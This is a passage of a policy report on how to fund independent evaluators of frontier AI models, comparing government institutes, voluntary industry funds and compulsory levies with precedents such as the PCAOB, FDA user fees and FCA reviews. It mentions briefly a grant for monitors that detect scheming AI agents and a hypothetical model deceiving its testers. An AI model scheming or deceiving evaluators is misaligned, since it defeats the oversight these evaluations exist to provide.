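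Government evaluators can already take advantage of their access to classified knowledge. The American centre's tasks in 2025 included developing and carrying out evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Officials at those departments and agencies may know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, which would let testers check whether a model helps with those steps. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for secrets, because much biological testing concerns unclassified laboratory skills.

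Public institutes must also answer to elected politicians. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. A legislature can question officials and change their budget or duties, whereas a donor-funded evaluator could stop publishing and owe an explanation mainly to its board and funders. ABC News reported in November that the centre had still not resumed publication. The centre was still advising others on how to test, however, and NIST was inviting comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027.

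### Politics, pay and procurement

A new government can change its evaluator's purpose. Under President Trump, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into a centre that its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". The centre kept testing models but also became industry's main point of contact in government.

A government evaluator can also run into trouble without an election. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer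 ties to the president could bring the centre influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have little chance of noticing without published reports.

Britain's institute has been steadier than its American counterpart. Its funding grew after a change of prime minister, but this was an easier test than the American institute faced because the same party remained in power.

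Public bodies that compete with AI companies for staff have a problem with pay. The general US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year in 2025. METR can raise its salaries if donors agree, but a government agency may need special permission or a change in the law to do the same. A government institute can instead offer access to secret information and a sense of public service. These will attract some excellent researchers, but may not keep them once they have families and mortgages.

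Public funding also tends to arrive slowly. Ten months after Britain announced its assurance fund, the OECD still described the spending as in the future and named no recipients. OpenAI, by comparison, reached its first agreements with embedded evaluators in about two months. Competitive tendering protects taxpayers from favouritism, but a test commissioned for one model may arrive after the developer has released the next. As a partial remedy, Stein and colleagues suggest that a government approve a pool of experts and agree general terms in advance, so that it can appoint one quickly when a new model appears.

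### The state's interest in its AI industry

A government that pays for evaluation may also want its AI companies to succeed. In 2025 the American centre was given the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite that finding to justify the kind of restriction the centre was supposed to oppose.

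The British government has a financial interest too. DSIT, the department that contains the AI Security Institute, set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with backing of up to £500 million. The Treasury's package of October 2026 added £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. Most of the frontier developers that the institute tests are American, which limits the conflict of interest for now. The conflict would become much more serious if a company in the government's portfolio became a frontier developer.

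Foreign developers can also become useful to the state. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, twice its public funding. Ministers could lose this support if the institute's findings angered either company, although the lab is not an evaluator and nothing suggests that the credits depend on favourable test results.

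Separating the body that promotes an industry from the one that examines it can reduce this kind of conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate regulator. Britain could similarly move the AI Security Institute out of the department that invests in AI and give it a statutory duty to publish. But the Treasury would still set its budget and have an interest in the tax revenue from a successful AI industry.

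## Voluntary pooled funds

Developers, donors and governments each have their own interests, so some proposals combine their money in a pooled fund that a separate body holds and uses to hire evaluators. If membership is voluntary, companies agree to give up the choice of evaluator but can later leave and choose their own again.

Suppose four developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund, and its administrator hires an evaluator to test one developer's model. That developer did not choose the evaluator and can't withhold payment, so the evaluator won't win more work by going easy on the model, provided the administrator ignores the developer's complaints. But the developer can refuse to pay next year, which would cost the fund a quarter of its income. An administrator worried about this might pick a more lenient evaluator or a less contentious subject to test. Pooling shifts the pressure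 from the evaluators to the administrator, and one administrator is easier to protect than several evaluators.

The other three contributors also limit the pressure, since they compete with the developer and would lose out if the fund favoured it. They are a weaker safeguard against leniency towards all four, because easy tests would benefit them all. A developer that expects to do badly can also stay out of the fund.

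### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest the industry has come to such a pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, announced it in October 2023. The other contributors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The companies and these donors together committed more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It is unclear how much each gave. The four companies had promised the White House that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise.

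The AI Safety Fund was held and administered by the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, rather than by the companies. A committee of independent experts, experienced grant-makers and experts from AI companies advised the institute from the start. In its *RFP* (2024), a call for research proposals on biosecurity, the fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not rule out a grant. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

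For the first round, in 2024, the fund invited researchers to apply. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The second round was an open competition that drew more than 100 proposals, 11 of which shared just over $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. One grant helped SecureBio develop a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory.

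These grants paid for research on how to test models, not for audits of particular companies. The fund supported research only on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers could therefore work without special access, which made them less dependent on the developers' goodwill. But they could not examine a model before its release, when a bad result would be most useful and developers would least want one.

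The fund also could not stop its grantees from forming other ties with its contributors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty among the second-round recipients. By late 2026, Apollo was working inside OpenAI, and Anthropic had named SecureBio and Accenture, the owner of Faculty, as evaluators.

### What Meridian's closure changed

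On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing after 28 years. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for American nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, has managed the fund directly since then.

The Forum is a much less independent administrator than Meridian was, and the change removed most of the separation between payer and evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says that fees from member companies fund the organisation and that representatives of those companies make up its board. The annual report names six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. All four companies that paid into the fund now help govern the body that manages it, as do two that were not original contributors.

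There is no public evidence that this changed who received money. Applicants for the second round had to submit proposals by January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, but the Forum made the awards that November. It describes a "rigorous review process" without saying who made the final choices. It is also unclear whether the advisory committee and the conflict-of-interest policy stayed in place after the handover. The grant to Apollo was for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, a subject unlikely to flatter developers.

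The change probably matters more for the money that remains. The Frontier Model Forum now puts the fund at $12 million, so the two rounds left less than $2.8 million, before any administrative costs. According to its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum has earmarked the remainder for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks". Companies that help decide which bottlenecks are urgent can steer research away from awkward questions without interfering with the results.

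Bak-Coleman asks whether putting a charity between AI companies and their evaluators removes any meaningful influence. The AI Safety Fund's history suggests that it can remove some, but only while the charity survives and the companies do not govern it. The separation ended without any contributor having to withdraw or make a threat. Meridian ran out of money for other reasons, and the industry's own association was the obvious replacement. A future fund could guard against this by naming an independent successor in its founding documents and keeping its money separate from the administrator's.

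### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund, which would pay for assessments as well as research. Their model is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association had a financial reason to inspect carefully, because it would have to pay for accidents caused by faults it missed. The AI Assessment Fund would not insure anyone, so it would need other reasons to be strict.

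The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each job and pay for the work. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had already announced its closure.

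Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is mostly money for data centres and chips:

contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending on general-purpose AI

Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion. A company at the bottom of that range would pay $9.5 million and one at the top $50 million, which they say is comparable to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. Four members would contribute $38 million to $200 million in total. A single contribution of $9.5 million would cover nearly two-thirds of the $15 million that METR thought it could use in 2026.

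The contributions would grow with the industry. A company spending $200 billion a year on AI infrastructure would owe $100 million, and one spending $400 billion would owe $200 million. Anthropic already plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation with Accenture. That is probably more than the formula would require, but Anthropic chose the firm it would work with.

This suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. The formula takes one dollar in every 2,000, which would hardly put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Companies would also give up the power to decide who examines them and on what terms, which is more valuable than the money.

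Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies that own the data centres and record the capital spending. If the formula were applied literally, a cloud company could be charged for its customer's models while the customer paid very little. A percentage of each developer's spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. Under either version, contributions would shrink in a downturn, as donors' grants do, so the fund would need reserves.

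Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates developers and could plausibly apply for money from such a fund. Despite this possible conflict of interest, the proposal deserves attention because it separates payment from the choice of assessor. Its account of what would keep companies paying is weaker.

### Competition law

Rivals that jointly pay for an inspector have to agree on some things, and American law restricts agreements between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on acceptable collaboration in December 2024, and the FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases instead. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on possible new guidance, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026).

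Despite the lack of guidelines, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes protecting such exchanges with an exemption modelled on one that Congress created for cybersecurity in 2015.

The public dispute in 2026 was about a more ambitious proposal, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already illegally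 agreed to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

A fund that only pays for tests is much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, because each member can still release whatever it likes. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. The legal risk would rise if members agreed to hold back any model that failed a test, or set a flat fee that small competitors could not afford. The 0.05% formula avoids the fee problem but requires companies to reveal what they spend on AI, which would be useful to their rivals. An independent administrator could collect those figures without sharing them, but this would be harder for the Forum because its board consists of the rivals' own staff.

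### Three precedents

Kalkar and colleagues describe three existing bodies that deal with voluntary funding in different ways. Each has solved part of the problem an AI evaluation fund would face, though none does quite what such a fund would do.

The Oversight Board hears appeals from users of Meta's platforms against decisions to remove or keep content. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has put in. The trust began with $130 million for six years, or nearly $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must approve any termination, so Meta can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. But Meta has periodically topped up the trust, and the board could not continue indefinitely if those payments stopped, so its protection is strongest just after a payment and weakens as the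 balance runs down.

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry fund it jointly, and separate research and review committees evaluate its projects independently of the sponsors and each other. The arrangement works partly because the sponsors have different interests, and each would distrust research that only the other had funded. Most frontier developers do not yet face safety rules whose strictness depends on such research, so they have less reason to share the cost. The institute is also a closer model for the AI Safety Fund's research grants than for audits, because it studies a hazard rather than passing or failing manufacturers.

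The International Accord covers safety in textile and garment factories. Clothing brands that sign it pay for its secretariat and country programmes. Their fees are set on a sliding scale and also depend on how many brands have signed. The brands are mainly paying to make their suppliers' factories safer, so a bad inspection report is a useful warning to them as well as an embarrassment. Businesses that buy AI models would be in a similar position if they funded tests of those models, whereas developers would be paying for inspections of themselves.

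### When a contributor leaves

The Accord's way of sharing costs would be riskier with only a few members. If 200 companies split a fixed bill equally and one left, the others would each pay about 0.5% more. If four developers split a $40 million bill and one left, the other three would each pay $13.3 million instead of $10 million, which would give them a reason to leave too.

Fees that rise with spending make a fund more dependent on its richest members. Suppose two members pay $50 million each and two pay $9.5 million each, the top and bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range. The fund would have $119 million and would lose 42% of it if one of the large contributors left. A large contributor could have much the same effect without leaving by disputing which of its spending counts as AI. The fund could limit this risk by capping each member's share of its budget and putting any excess into reserve.

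If members paid in advance, an irrevocable trust would protect several years of work. Someone would still have to refill it, as with Meta's trust, so the best time to ask for more money is well before it runs low. If the trustees wait until the last year, they will be negotiating with a company while their evaluators are testing its models.

Multi-year commitments can avoid that deadline if they roll forward. For example, a member might have to give three years' notice before it stopped paying, so a company angered by a report would keep funding evaluations while the fund looked for other money. These commitments would have to be enforceable contracts, because a company can easily abandon a pledge. They should also end at different times, or the fund could lose all its members in the same year.

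Public co-funding makes a fund less dependent on each company. If a government paid half of a $40 million budget and four developers shared the rest, one company's departure would cost the fund 12.5% of its budget instead of 25%. But the government would then be the largest contributor, and a new administration could do more damage by withdrawing than any developer could. Donors could take part of the public share, as they did in the AI Safety Fund, although many of them have ties to the same companies.

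In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally. The government would supervise the fund without necessarily paying for it, and companies that opt in would pay fees. The clearinghouse would be a sturdier intermediary than Meridian and a more independent one than the Forum, but companies could presumably still opt out.

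None of these remedies guarantees evaluators access to models. A developer could leave its contribution in an irrevocable trust and still refuse to let the fund's evaluators see its next model. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but the heaviest penalty a voluntary fund can usually impose is expulsion, which a company that wanted to escape scrutiny might welcome.

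## Compulsory fees and centrally assigned evaluators

A developer can leave a voluntary fund or refuse to let the fund's evaluators see its models. A legislature could remove both options. Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed design of this kind in November 2026. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and an administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American legal term for evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated.

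No legislature has adopted the design. Kalkar and colleagues mention no levy in their summary of eight American laws and bills on independent evaluation, current to October 2026, although several of these would require frontier developers to undergo evaluation.

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and some also work for Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, two other organisations in the field. They want evaluation to extend beyond frontier models to many more products, such as classroom AI tutors, which would create much more work for organisations like theirs. Their design is still worth examining because it specifies rules that other proposals leave vague.

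### The law and the fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues would charge developers rather than taxpayers because developers profit from the products that create the risk. They also cite an economic argument that companies know the dangers of their own activities better than anyone else but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

The law would make companies pay in advance and let the administrator take legal action over unpaid fees. It would forbid companies from suppressing an evaluator's concerns. It would also set rules for refilling the fund's reserve, giving refunds, and handling a company's insolvency. Payment in advance is especially useful because the evaluator's money would already be in the fund when the company first saw an unwelcome draft.

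The fund administrator would operate under the body that designates evaluators but have its own governance, and neither companies nor evaluators could take part in it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. An independent auditor would check its accounts each year and publish the results. These rules would prevent the fund from passing to an association that its contributors help govern, as the AI Safety Fund did.

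Each company's fee would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families it has, how much they change, and how complex they are to assess. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate for smaller firms. Charging by workload is fair in one sense, but it would give developers a financial reason to argue for simpler evaluations that need less access. A fee based only on revenue would avoid this problem.

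### The five accounts

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves and for continued monitoring.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents, and checks that a company has fixed a problem.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** pays for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods, through open grants with time limits.
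- **Public reporting** pays for compiling and publishing findings from many evaluations together.
- **Administration and oversight** pays for assigning work, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews.

Kalkar and colleagues do not say how large each account should be. If a $200 million fund put $120 million into core verification and each evaluation cost $4 million, it could pay for 30 evaluations a year, or six for each of five developers. The other $80 million might go to the reserve ($30 million), shared methods ($25 million), administration ($20 million) and reporting ($5 million).

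The reserve needs protection because repeat tests are easy to cut. No product launch depends on them, and they can embarrass both the developer and the first evaluator, so under the design neither party could veto a repeat test. The administrator could appoint a "skilled IVO panel" of evaluators who had no part in the original work to examine a disputed finding. In the earlier model of an evaluator's incentives, the reserve raises p, the chance that someone discovers a softened finding.

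Documented evidence of risk would have to trigger spending from the reserve, but it is unclear who would decide whether the evidence was strong enough. The administrator could hardly decide this alone, since Kalkar and colleagues want it to pay evaluators without reading their findings. The designation body is the obvious candidate because it would receive the full reports.

### Bids, assignment and payment

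Suppose the fund commissions an evaluation of whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignment of an evaluator. Developers and evaluators could comment on the technical content of the request for proposals but could not vote on who got the work.

Each interested evaluator would then bid by submitting an evaluation plan that states the exact question, the model version, the methods, and the evidence and access needed to reach a conclusion. The committee would first reject bids that were technically weak, insecure, or short of expertise or staff, and then compare the prices of the rest. This order makes it harder for an evaluator to win by offering a cheap, superficial test, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

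If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition, taking into account each one's results in earlier quality reviews. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not ask for one it preferred. Under a published rota, the developer could work out which evaluator came next and start doing it favours, a problem that a lottery would avoid.

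The plan would also set rules for the evaluator's access to information. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Withholding information could not earn developers a pass, so they would have less to gain from it.

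The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered its evidence in a form others could inspect, and submitted the final report. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its plan, documenting and justifying any changes. It would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding additional failures, which guards against both leniency and alarmism.

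Paying evaluators to follow a plan could discourage them from investigating unexpected findings. An evaluator testing for biological misuse might notice that the model was deceiving its testers, which the plan didn't cover. Kalkar and colleagues allow further exploration if the report separates it from the planned tests, but a change in scope or budget would need the designation body's review. The fund could solve much of this problem by setting aside part of each contract, perhaps 15%, for unplanned work.

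### The American audit regulator's support fee

For collecting money, the design copies the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB adopts a budget and sets an "accounting support fee", which may not exceed the expenses it is entitled to recover. The SEC must approve both. The PCAOB then divides the fee among public companies and the firms that trade securities, and can take legal action against those that do not pay.

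The fee for 2026 was $306 million, down from $375.9 million in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Public companies owed $280.3 million of it and securities firms $25.7 million. The PCAOB's total 2026 budget was $362.1 million, about three-quarters of it for staff. The PCAOB has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval when Umesh (2026) reported it in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* on 23 November.

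This is good evidence that a nonprofit with legal backing can collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the companies its work concerns. It provides little evidence about central assignment, because the fee pays for overseeing auditors, not for the audits, and American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Drug-review fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, has charged drug companies for reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The companies run clinical trials and the FDA's staff review the results. In the 2025 financial year the agency collected $1.458 billion in fees, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees covered 77% of the $1.759 billion it spent on the programme.

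In the 2027 financial year, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for a drug application that needs clinical data, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each eligible approved product. The FDA pools the fees, so a company's payment does not go specifically to the people who review its drug.

The FDA aims to raise 80% of its fee revenue from the annual charges and 20% from applications. This split is useful because applications are hard to predict. In the 2024 financial year, application fees were 25% below the estimate, but annual charges were 6% above theirs, so total revenue was almost exactly as estimated. If an AI fund charged only for each new model, its income would depend on developers' release schedules. Companies might also be encouraged to call a new model a minor update to avoid the fee.

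Two other features could carry over to AI. The FDA can waive fees, for instance when a small business submits its first application. Waivers and exceptions covered about 43% of applications in 2025, measured in full-fee equivalents, mostly for drugs that treat rare diseases. The law also stops Congress from replacing all public spending with fees, because the FDA may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, which was about $288 million in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues want to spare taxpayers, so their fund would have no such public contribution.

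### Skilled-person reviews

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a financial firm it has concerns about and make the firm pay. An outside expert, known as a "skilled person", carries out the review, and the FCA always sets the scope. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it used this power 31 times that year. The 19 reviews completed in the year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a far lower cost, £257,940, for one review of an insurance intermediary.

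The firm under review usually proposes its own reviewer. Firms appointed the reviewer in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA did so in the other five. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* says that the regulator must approve the firm's choice, and that none of the eight reviews commissioned between April and June 2026 used direct appointment. A consultant quoted by Insurance Times said the FCA generally picks the reviewer itself when it has less trust in a firm's senior managers and wants more control.

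Approval lets the FCA reject an obviously unsuitable reviewer, but a reviewer known to be lenient could still win more work from firms. The FCA's control of the scope is the better feature to copy because it prevents a firm from steering the reviewer towards its own strengths.

None of the three precedents therefore combines pooled compulsory fees with central assignment of every evaluator. The Gujarat trial came much closer, but it covered a few hundred factories with measurable pollution, which is a simpler case than a few AI companies.

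### A $200 million levy

Suppose the law sets a budget of $200 million a year for evaluating five frontier developers and divides it by their revenue from AI:

levy on a developer = $200 million × its revenue ÷ all five developers' revenue

The last column of the table assumes that the largest developer leaves a voluntary fund and the other four cover its share.

| Share of revenue | Payment with all five | Payment after the largest leaves a voluntary fund |
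|---|---|---|
| 40% | $80 million | Nothing |
| 30% | $60 million | $100 million |
| 15% | $30 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $33.3 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $16.7 million |

Every remaining member's bill rises by two-thirds. If the second-largest developer also leaves, the smallest must pay $33.3 million to maintain the full budget. The members would more probably refuse to pay the increase, and the fund would shrink to $120 million. The developer with the largest business would then have escaped evaluation and weakened the evaluation of its competitors.

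Under a levy, the largest developer owes $80 million a year even if it dislikes its evaluator. If it refused to pay and went to court, the fund would lose about $1.5 million a week. The FDA's drug programme aims to keep a reserve worth 10 to 14 weeks of its operating costs. For a fund that spends $200 million a year, that would be $38 million to $54 million, enough to replace the missing payments for about 25 to 35 weeks. A lawsuit could last longer than that, so the law should require companies to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards.

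A levy also means the fund does not have to negotiate with its largest payer, so that company has less influence even if it never threatens to leave. But the company could still lobby the legislature to cut the fund's total budget. Halving the budget to $100 million would save the company $40 million a year.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much evaluation a developer needs. A start-up with few customers might have a very dangerous model, and a large company might earn most of its money from harmless uses of an old one. This matters little if the administrator spends the money according to risk, regardless of who contributed it. The law would still need to define AI revenue carefully, because a company that also sold advertising and cloud computing could otherwise book its AI income under those businesses.

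### Dependence on the industry's fees

No single company can threaten a levy-funded evaluator by withholding payment, but an industry may still have influence over a body that depends on its fees. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years. BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, counts six renewals. The current authority expires in September 2027, and the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* says the agency will need new legislation to keep collecting fees. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose about three-quarters of its money for drug review, so it has a strong interest in keeping the companies' support.

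The companies wanted faster decisions in return for their fees. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees helped pay for the staff who made faster reviews possible, and patients benefited when good drugs arrived sooner.

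The deadlines may have reduced safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two co-authors found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely than those approved at other times to have later safety problems, including withdrawal from the market and changes to safety labels (Harvard News Office, 2008). Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal.

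The study was observational, so the drugs approved near deadlines may have differed from other drugs in ways besides timing. It also concerns deadlines more than funding, since a tax-funded regulator could also rush to meet a deadline and a fee-funded one could work without deadlines. But the same deal introduced both fees and deadlines, and AI developers would probably ask for something similar. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases, so even a six-month review would span several releases.

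Legislators could limit the danger by letting evaluators who miss a deadline publish an incomplete finding that states which tests remain. Developers would get a prompt answer, and the public would know how much to rely on it. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would instead put evaluators under pressure to rush their work. A permanent fee would also help, because the administrator would not have to seek the industry's support again every five years.

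### Too few evaluators to rotate

An administrator can rotate evaluators only if there are enough qualified ones. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified, and that this group overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those developers already hire. They warn that this could produce a "monoculture" of evaluators with similar ideas about which risks matter.

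With only two or three qualified evaluators, rotation or a lottery would keep sending the same ones back to each developer. The evaluators could also charge high prices, because a firm with one competitor has little reason to bid low. Even in the long-established British system, the 31 reviews in 2025/26 went to only 11 firms, across subjects from financial crime to technology.

Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists form consortia or work as subcontractors, with one organisation responsible for the result. This would help a small biology laboratory that could design an experiment but not secure a frontier model. The account for shared methods and new entrants would pay for training. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges, but warn against lowering quality to do so.

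Money alone does not fix staff shortages quickly. In 2025 the FDA's main drug centre filled only one of the four reviewer positions it had created with fee money to handle a growing workload. The programme spent less than planned, and the fee money it carried forward grew by about $117 million. A federal hiring freeze that year probably explains part of this, and a nonprofit fund would have more freedom over hiring and pay. Still, a new AI fund that collected $200 million in its first year might be unable to spend it well.

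It would make sense to begin with a smaller levy, spend a large share of it on training and methods, and raise the levy as more evaluators qualify. In the meantime, the administrator could reserve central assignment for evaluations of the most dangerous capabilities. But evaluators would still depend on developers for the rest of their work, and might be reluctant to offend a company that was also a private client.

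### Who controls the administrator

A fund administrator would decide who evaluates every frontier developer, so anyone who wanted lenient evaluations would need to influence only one organisation. Kalkar and colleagues try to protect the administrator from such influence with published rules, fixed terms for the committee, and a ban on companies taking part in its governance. Keeping findings from the administrator also helps, because it cannot punish an evaluator for a report it hasn't read. But developers would probably complain publicly about harsh reports, so the administrator would still learn about them.

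Control over the budget gives politicians another way to influence an evaluator. When the SEC approved the PCAOB's 2026 budget, it also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's authority and compared the support fee to a tax. A body that can charge companies without their consent does need someone to restrain its spending, but a government hostile to evaluation could use the same power to cut off the body's funding without repealing the law.

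The PCAOB has also changed direction in ways that worry some defenders of strict auditing. In June 2026 it proposed dropping several quality control standards, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close the office that represented investors' interests, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. These changes show that an overseer's priorities can change even when its funding is secured by law. They might reduce bureaucracy, and they don't prove that auditors or politicians have captured the PCAOB.

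Compulsory fees do not make an evaluator's funding fully secure. In 2026 the PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million under a law that limits federal spending, even though the money came from companies rather than taxpayers. A law creating an AI fund could exempt the fund from such limits and set a minimum budget for several years. It could also require the body that approves the budget to publish its reasons for any cut, so that the public could at least see who had weakened the evaluations.

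### Foreign developers

A country can make foreign companies pay fees because they want access to its market. The FDA's separate programme for generic drugs charges both domestic and foreign factories. For fiscal year 2027, a domestic factory that makes active ingredients owes $39,680 and a foreign one owes $54,680, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

An AI levy could work the same way if it applied to sales in the country, wherever the developer had its headquarters. An American company could not avoid it by moving abroad while keeping its American customers. Collecting from a foreign company with no local staff or assets would be harder, but the law could bar businesses from buying its services until it paid.

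Compulsory fees are hard to collect from a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The developer may earn nothing in the country, so it would owe nothing under a levy based on revenue, and customs officers cannot stop a file at the border. Legislators could charge the cloud companies that run such models for paying customers, but people who run them on their own computers would still pay nothing.

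The fund could still evaluate these models. Evaluators could test downloaded weights without the developer's permission and examine them more deeply than many commercial models, but they would not see the training data or the company's internal safety practices. Domestic developers would probably object, since they would in effect be paying for tests of a foreign competitor. However, ignoring dangerous models because their makers had paid nothing would leave the public exposed to the risks those models pose.

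## What a fund would buy in each risk domain

A fund's administrator has to decide which dangers to test for, whoever pays into the fund. Each risk domain (a class of harm that needs its own expertise) has its own costs and shortages, because a virologist, for example, can't readily judge whether a model could hack into a bank.

### The cost of an evaluation

Some of the best public evidence on testing prices comes from Britain, which publishes many government contracts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its parent department, DSIT, buy much of their testing from outside suppliers. The published contract values exclude the institute's staff costs, and some may be maximums rather than the amounts paid.

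Specialists are expensive. AISI (2024) valued less than three months of cyber evaluation and advice at £293,151, or about £1.3 million a year at the same rate. The hardest work also costs more per hour. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studied more than 1,000 professionals who train and evaluate AI through the recruitment platform micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, but those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more. The data come from a single company, so other evaluators may pay different rates.

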